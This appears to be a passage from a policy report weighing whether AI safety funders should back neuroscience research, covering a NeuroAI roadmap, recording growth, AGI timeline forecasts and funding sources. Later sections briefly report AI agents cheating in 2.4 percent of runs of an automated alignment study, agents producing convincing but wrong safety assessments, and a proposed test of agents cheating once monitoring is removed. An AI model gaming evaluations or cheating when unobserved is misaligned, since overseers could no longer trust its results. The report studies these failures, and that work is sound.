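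| Inferring the brain's loss functions | Specification | Weak | Small for social drives, larger for curiosity | Designers of reinforcement learning agents |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Specification, robustness | Mixed | Small | University laboratories |
| Reverse-engineering the senses | Robustness | Moderate for noise, weak for attacks | Moderate, mostly in vision | Makers of cars, robots and cameras |
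| Embodied digital twins | Simulation | Very weak | Moderate, mostly in movement | Robotics companies |
| Better cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance | Weak | Possibly large | AI companies |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulation | Very weak | Possibly large | Neuroscientists, then brain-inspired AI companies |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Specification | Very weak | Possibly large | Laboratories with a lot of computing power |

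Interpretability rates highest on evidence because neuroscience contributed to methods that people have used on real models, including tuning curves and probably sparse coding. Most of that contribution is in the past, so the rating is a weaker guide to the value of new brain research. Interpretability would also advance capabilities modestly, because finding a model's faults helps a company improve its product. AI companies would benefit first because they have full access to the most powerful models.

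Research on the brain's reward system would help safety much more, relative to capabilities, than most of the research listed, provided it concentrates on social drives. Developers can build a powerful agent without a social drive such as compassion, whereas curiosity would help any agent explore. The evidence is weak because, although researchers have found innate social circuits in mice, nobody has yet used one to make an AI system behave better. The people who already design rewards for AI systems would probably be the first to try.

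The evidence on brain data is mixed because the roadmap counts training on human judgments as brain data. Similarity judgments helped vision models generalise, but recordings haven't clearly added anything that behaviour or text couldn't supply, and the study of moral judgment found no reliable benefit. This also keeps the capability gain from recordings small, since a company would choose the cheaper behavioural or text data. Universities would do this work first because they have the scanners and can work with small models.

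Modeling networks on biological senses has made them better at handling noise and distortion, but adversarial training still works much better against deliberate attacks. The likely gain is in ordinary vision, which would also be useful to companies that sell machines with cameras. Embodied twins rate lower on evidence because realistic movement in a virtual rat doesn't show that a twin would inherit an animal's caution or sociability. Robotics companies could use the virtual rat's control of movement even if twins didn't inherit those traits.

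The three proposals that might bring large capability gains would do so for different reasons. Better cognitive architectures aim at planning and learning from few examples. AI companies want these abilities and have the computing power to scale them up. A model has predicted people's choices across many psychology tasks, but the readable programs that would help with safety mostly don't exist yet. Detailed brain simulations could reveal learning rules if they became accurate enough. Neuroscientists would run them first, but companies such as Flourish are looking for the same rules, and SiliconANGLE lists Alphabet's investment arm GV among Flourish's backers. An evolutionary curriculum is meant to produce more general agents, though the case for it rests on a toy calculation and an analogy with dogs.

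### Where the roadmap would put its largest projects

Mineault and colleagues say they have highlighted ways for NeuroAI to improve safety without dramatically increasing capabilities. Their recommendations don't consistently favour those ways. They suggest five kinds of project for a coordinated effort:

- better devices for recording from brains
- large recordings of natural behaviour
- virtual animals, in an environment that could grow into an evolutionary curriculum
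- reconstructions of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex
- large AI models that simulate neural activity in many species

None of these descriptions mentions social drives or the hypothalamus. Ordinary academic research would cover brain data for robustness, interpretability tools and tests of human-like representation, all of which have small or modest capability gains in the table. The work is split this way because instruments and simulations need large teams, while a university laboratory can fine-tune a network. But it means some of the largest efforts would go to some of the riskiest proposals.

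The simulated mouse cortex conflicts most directly with Byrnes's order. It would use simplified neurons, and if it left out learning, it might reveal little of value to AI developers, but it would also explain little about how an animal comes to behave safely. A funder who accepted Byrnes's argument would start with the mouse hypothalamus and brainstem. Mineault and colleagues do recommend studying the drives that mammals share, but as one of several ways to infer the brain's objectives.

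### Safeguards and their costs

Choosing topics by their expected use is the easiest safeguard, because a funder can apply it before there are any results to leak. A grant programme could support work on how the brain calculates social rewards and decline work on how the cortex updates its connections. It would then miss some useful science, including research on memory disorders. The boundary between these topics is also unclear. A songbird's judgment of its own song depends on what its cortical areas have learned, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that some human rewards may work similarly. If they do, a strict rule might exclude some of the research needed to explain human values.

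Restricting publication comes later and has greater drawbacks. A project could release maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first and hold back the cortex, or give the full data only to approved researchers. But Marblestone and Payne justify public funding partly on the grounds that an open map is a public good that no company has enough reason to pay for. They expect it to help researchers study autism, schizophrenia and depression, and they plan a public event where alignment researchers would search the maps for useful circuits. Limiting access would reduce discoveries in medicine and alignment as well as in AI capabilities.

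Secrecy has the same problem in a stronger form. The critic of emulation points out that a small, isolated group may never solve the safety problem it is keeping secrets to solve. Even a rival who learns just that something is possible has a better idea of where to look. One proposal is to copy a brain without trying to understand it, and to close the project without sharing anything if the copy fails. The critic doubts this could work, because researchers would need partial models to make the job manageable, and tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

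Professional norms or an international treaty could discourage research on new learning algorithms in every field. The critic thinks that stigma, academic norms and law together might delay AGI significantly, though not forever. Such pressure could also make safety researchers afraid to discuss their work. Byrnes considers a broad restriction extremely unlikely, partly because much of this research is done by people who test small models and post the results online. He recalls that the United States once tried to apply export controls to an algorithm, which failed in practice before a court found them unconstitutional.

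## Can neuroscience deliver in time, and should AI safety funders pay for it?

Research with little risk of spillover can still finish too late to help. Mineault and colleagues fitted a trend to brain recordings made since 1990. The number of neurons researchers can record at once doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with calcium imaging, which films neurons that light up when active. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a more recent figure from the research group Epoch AI, which has the world's total AI computing capacity doubling every seven months.

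The table shows what these rates imply over the roadmap's seven years. The roadmap's target for electrodes is a doubling every two years, which Mineault and colleagues call "structurally feasible" with enough money and a concerted effort.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2.5 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, at the target rate | 2 years | 11 times |
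| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 21 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 340 times |
| World AI computing capacity | 7 months | 4,100 times |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 16,000 times |

Neuroscientists need to collect enough data for a particular safety method early enough for developers to use it, and they don't have to keep pace with chip makers to do so. But growth in recording helps less than it appears to from the table, because a digital twin's performance improves only with the logarithm of the amount of data. At the slope estimated for mouse V1, 21 times as much data would raise the score of a twin's shared core from 80 percent to about 86 percent, and 2.5 times as much would raise it to about 82 percent.

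Some goals are out of reach at these rates. Mineault and colleagues expect imaging to reach 10 million neurons by 2035, a seventh of a mouse brain. They also warn that their trend ignores signal quality, which varies a lot between imaging methods.

### When might powerful AI arrive?

The roadmap's seven years end in late 2031, about four years too late on the shortest prominent forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

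Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. Since one report changed their forecast this much, another could reverse the change.

At the other end is the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions,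 gave a median date of 2047.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, about six months before METR's estimate, and its forecast may be too cautious. It expected that by the end of the year the best AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a person 3 to 4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

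How much the delay matters depends on which forecast a funder believes. Suppose a result is useful only if it arrives before AI beats top experts at nearly everything. The 50 percent below is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range. The other figures for the two forecasts are assumptions that roughly fit them.

| Forecast | Chance that a result from late 2027 is in time | Chance that a result from late 2031 is in time | How much more valuable the later result must be |
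|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 50% | 5% | 10 times |
| Half and half | 74% | 48% | 1.6 times |
| Expert panel | 98% | 90% | 1.1 times |

A funder who is fairly sure of the short forecast should ignore nearly all seven-year projects. A funder torn between the two forecasts should support a slow project only if it is at least about 1.6 times as valuable as a fast one, a threshold that a good project might meet. A pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would help slow projects, but funders can't count on one.

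### Won't AI speed up neuroscience too?

Neuroscience has already delivered in brain mapping, by cutting the cost of proofreading. Mineault and colleagues report that proofreading the map of a fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years. By one estimate, proofreading a mouse's would take between 300,000 and a million person-years and account for more than 97 percent of the project's budget. If software could do all the proofreading for free, mapping a mouse brain would cost only the $200–300 million needed for imaging.

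Imaging would then be the bottleneck. In theory, an array of four of the fastest reported electron microscopes can image a cubic millimetre in five weeks. A mouse brain is about 500 times that size, so one array would need about 48 years, and seven arrays would need about seven. Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes. Better software doesn't speed up the microscopes or shorten the time mice need to mature and recover from surgery.

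This is one reason to collect data early. If analysis becomes fast while experiments stay slow, future AI researchers could start immediately on existing recordings instead of waiting for new ones. The recordings would also be available to anyone trying to make AI more capable.

AI also speeds up other safety research, some of which needs no animals or microscopes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults, including deception and flattery, out of small language models. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics card and got a score, for up to 48 hours. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best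 method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. The researchers also excluded the 2.4 percent of runs in which the agents cheated. But the half-hour cycle is a real advantage, since a neuroscientist may have to wait months to learn whether an idea about a brain circuit is right.

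AI agents do best where a benchmark already exists, and much of safety research has none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Some questions, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about a system in the real world, have no clear criteria for grading answers, and people make systematic errors when judging them. Training agents to win human approval would then concentrate their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

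A defender of neuroscience could use that last point to argue that evidence from brains might be wrong in different ways from evidence produced by AI agents studying AI, so it could be worth having even if it were no better. If two safety checks each miss a dangerous system one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred when their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten when both depend on the same false assumption. Hoping for such independent evidence is reasonable, but neuroscience hasn't yet supplied a check of this kind, and its errors would be less independent if the same AI models analysed the brain data. Neuroscience also has its own questions with no set criteria for grading answers, such as whether a circuit that makes voles bond would make a machine trustworthy.

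### What the roadmap asks for, and who pays now

Mineault and colleagues want coordinated teams to build the expensive instruments, datasets and simulations, while ordinary academic grants would fund cheaper work, such as developing interpretability tools. The instruments would include electrodes that can stay in the brain for a long time and functional ultrasound, for use in people as well as animals. They add that serious work would need as much computing power as the leading AI models use.

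The roadmap doesn't estimate what its recommendations would cost, but Marblestone and Payne's plan to map five brains for $150 million gives an idea of the scale. It suggests that the large projects could be run by a national laboratory, a research non-profit, an ambitious startup or a "focused research organization", a non-profit team set up to build one particular thing. Marblestone works at Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations, and Payne works at one of them, E11 Bio, so they know the model well but also have a stake in it.

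The US government's BRAIN Initiative, the largest public funder in this area, has had an erratic budget. According to the American Brain Coalition, an advocacy group, it fell to $321 million in the 2025 fiscal year, more than 52 percent below its 2023 peak. *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Congress then raised it by a third, to $429 million for 2026. But $195 million of that came from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose funding ends after the 2026 fiscal year. Unless Congress replaces that money, about $234 million remains.

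Individual laboratories have had a harder time than the totals suggest. The National Institutes of Health has been committing several years of a grant's money at once, which leaves less for new grants and contributed to a 37 percent drop in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025. A former official told The Transmitter that agencies and laboratories have lost so many people that they will struggle to do the work even if budgets recover.

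Private donors have promised larger sums. Astera, a research institute, has committed more than $600 million over ten years to neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Its co-founder, McCaleb, promised over $1 billion over the coming decade to AGI research based on the brain, with Tsao working alongside the AI team (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, 2026). McCaleb wants the result to be safe and aligned, but he also wants to accelerate its development, so a safety funder who worries about spillover has reason to look closely before adding money.

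The sums behind the roadmap are smaller. The Amaranth Foundation's *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience* reports more than $50 million donated and committed over the past few years, on subjects including NeuroAI and the genetics of people who live to 100. The foundation's news list, reproduced in the grant directory Granted AI, includes PRISM, E11 Bio's first step towards cheaper brain mapping.

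The Foresight Institute has also promoted neurotechnology on safety grounds. One project it describes would control and measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs, on the theory that this would help people build more predictable AI. A worm with 302 neurons is a long way from an AI system, and Foresight's description doesn't explain how the knowledge would transfer.

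Funders whose main concern is AI risk have mostly supported neuroscience indirectly. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 for a summer fellowship in which academics look for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). It had also supported PIBBSS in 2023. The grant funds fellows and their research, which costs much less than buying microscopes, and its stated purpose does not limit them to studying brains.

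The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, has a little over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Astera's neuroscience programme alone will spend about six times that in an average year. Neuroscience is well funded by the standards of AI safety, even after the cuts. Giving the BRAIN Initiative an extra $1 million would raise its 2026 budget by about 0.2 percent and would probably change nothing about AI. The same money could make a difference if it paid for research on a question that health and science funders have no reason to ask.

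### Do the medical benefits count?

Better brain research is much more certain to benefit medicine and science than to benefit AI safety. The medical and scientific benefits are a good reason for the BRAIN Initiative to fund it. They matter less to a funder concerned only with AI risk, but still have some relevance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million and produces medical results worth $8 million and safety results worth $4 million. A funder who values both should pay for it, because the results are worth $12 million in total. A funder who values only safety would get $4 million of value for $10 million if it paid the full cost. But if health funders put in $8 million, the safety funder could add the last $2 million and get safety results worth twice what it spent.

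That works only if the project wouldn't go ahead without the extra $2 million. If health funders would have paid for everything, the safety funder has made no difference. Cuts to the BRAIN Initiative make it more likely that a project depends on the safety grant. They also make it tempting to use safety money to replace lost medical research funding, which some people may think worthwhile but which isn't AI safety.

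It is safer to fund work that a medical project would leave out. If a laboratory is already recording from a monkey's visual cortex, a modest grant could pay for extra sessions with adversarial images. If another is mapping the hypothalamus to study obesity, a grant could extend the mapping to neighbouring circuits for social behaviour.

### What would persuade a safety funder?

A safety funder needs to know whether neuroscience would improve safety more than the best alternative at the same price. Most studies so far have compared a brain-inspired method with doing nothing or with a weak control. A safety funder would do better to start with direct comparisons against the best alternative, because most of them are cheap and health and science funders have their own reasons to buy instruments.

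For vision, the roadmap itself recommends testing against the best existing defences. Two teams could get the same computing budget, with one using adversarial training alone and the other adding recordings of how neurons respond to attacked pictures. Brain data would deserve more funding if the second team's network did clearly better against kinds of attack that neither team had trained on. A tie would count against brain data, because the recordings cost extra.

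The proposed study of flattery would be an adequate test of whether human brain data is worth funding. To pass, brain scans would have to predict raters' later opinions better than everything the raters said and did at the time. If they can't, funders have little reason to pay for larger scanning projects.

Researchers could run a first test of Byrnes's ideas about reward without any new neuroscience. They could train small agents on a task with an incentive to cheat. Some agents would get a reward based only on visible behaviour, and others would get one that also depends on their internal activity, as Byrnes thinks human pride and shame do. The researchers would then remove the monitoring and count how often each group cheats. Less cheating in the second group would make it much more attractive to find out how the brain works, though it wouldn't show that the brain works this way. A failure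 would be harder to interpret because the agents are so simple.

Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with ideas from neuroscientists could also show whether neuroscience is a good source of ideas. In the original, agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the human ideas brought no improvement. Even if all 60 runs used five agents for the full 48 hours, the agents would cost about $58,000, plus the graphics cards. The test would cover only faults that already have benchmarks, so it would be unfair to neuroscientists who think their contribution lies elsewhere.

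Grants of this size already exist. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute at Stanford has offered up to $125,000 for a one-year project combining AI and neuroscience. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme awards $4.5–5.5 million a year in grants that typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and aims to decide on applications within eight weeks of a deadline. A computational test that started in early 2027 could produce results within the year, soon enough to be of some use even on the short forecast.

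A funder who still wanted to back one of the large projects could fund it in stages. With electrodes, for example, the number of neurons recorded at once would grow by about 30 percent in two years on the present trend, whereas the roadmap's target is to double it. After two years of funding, the funder could see which was happening and decide whether to continue.
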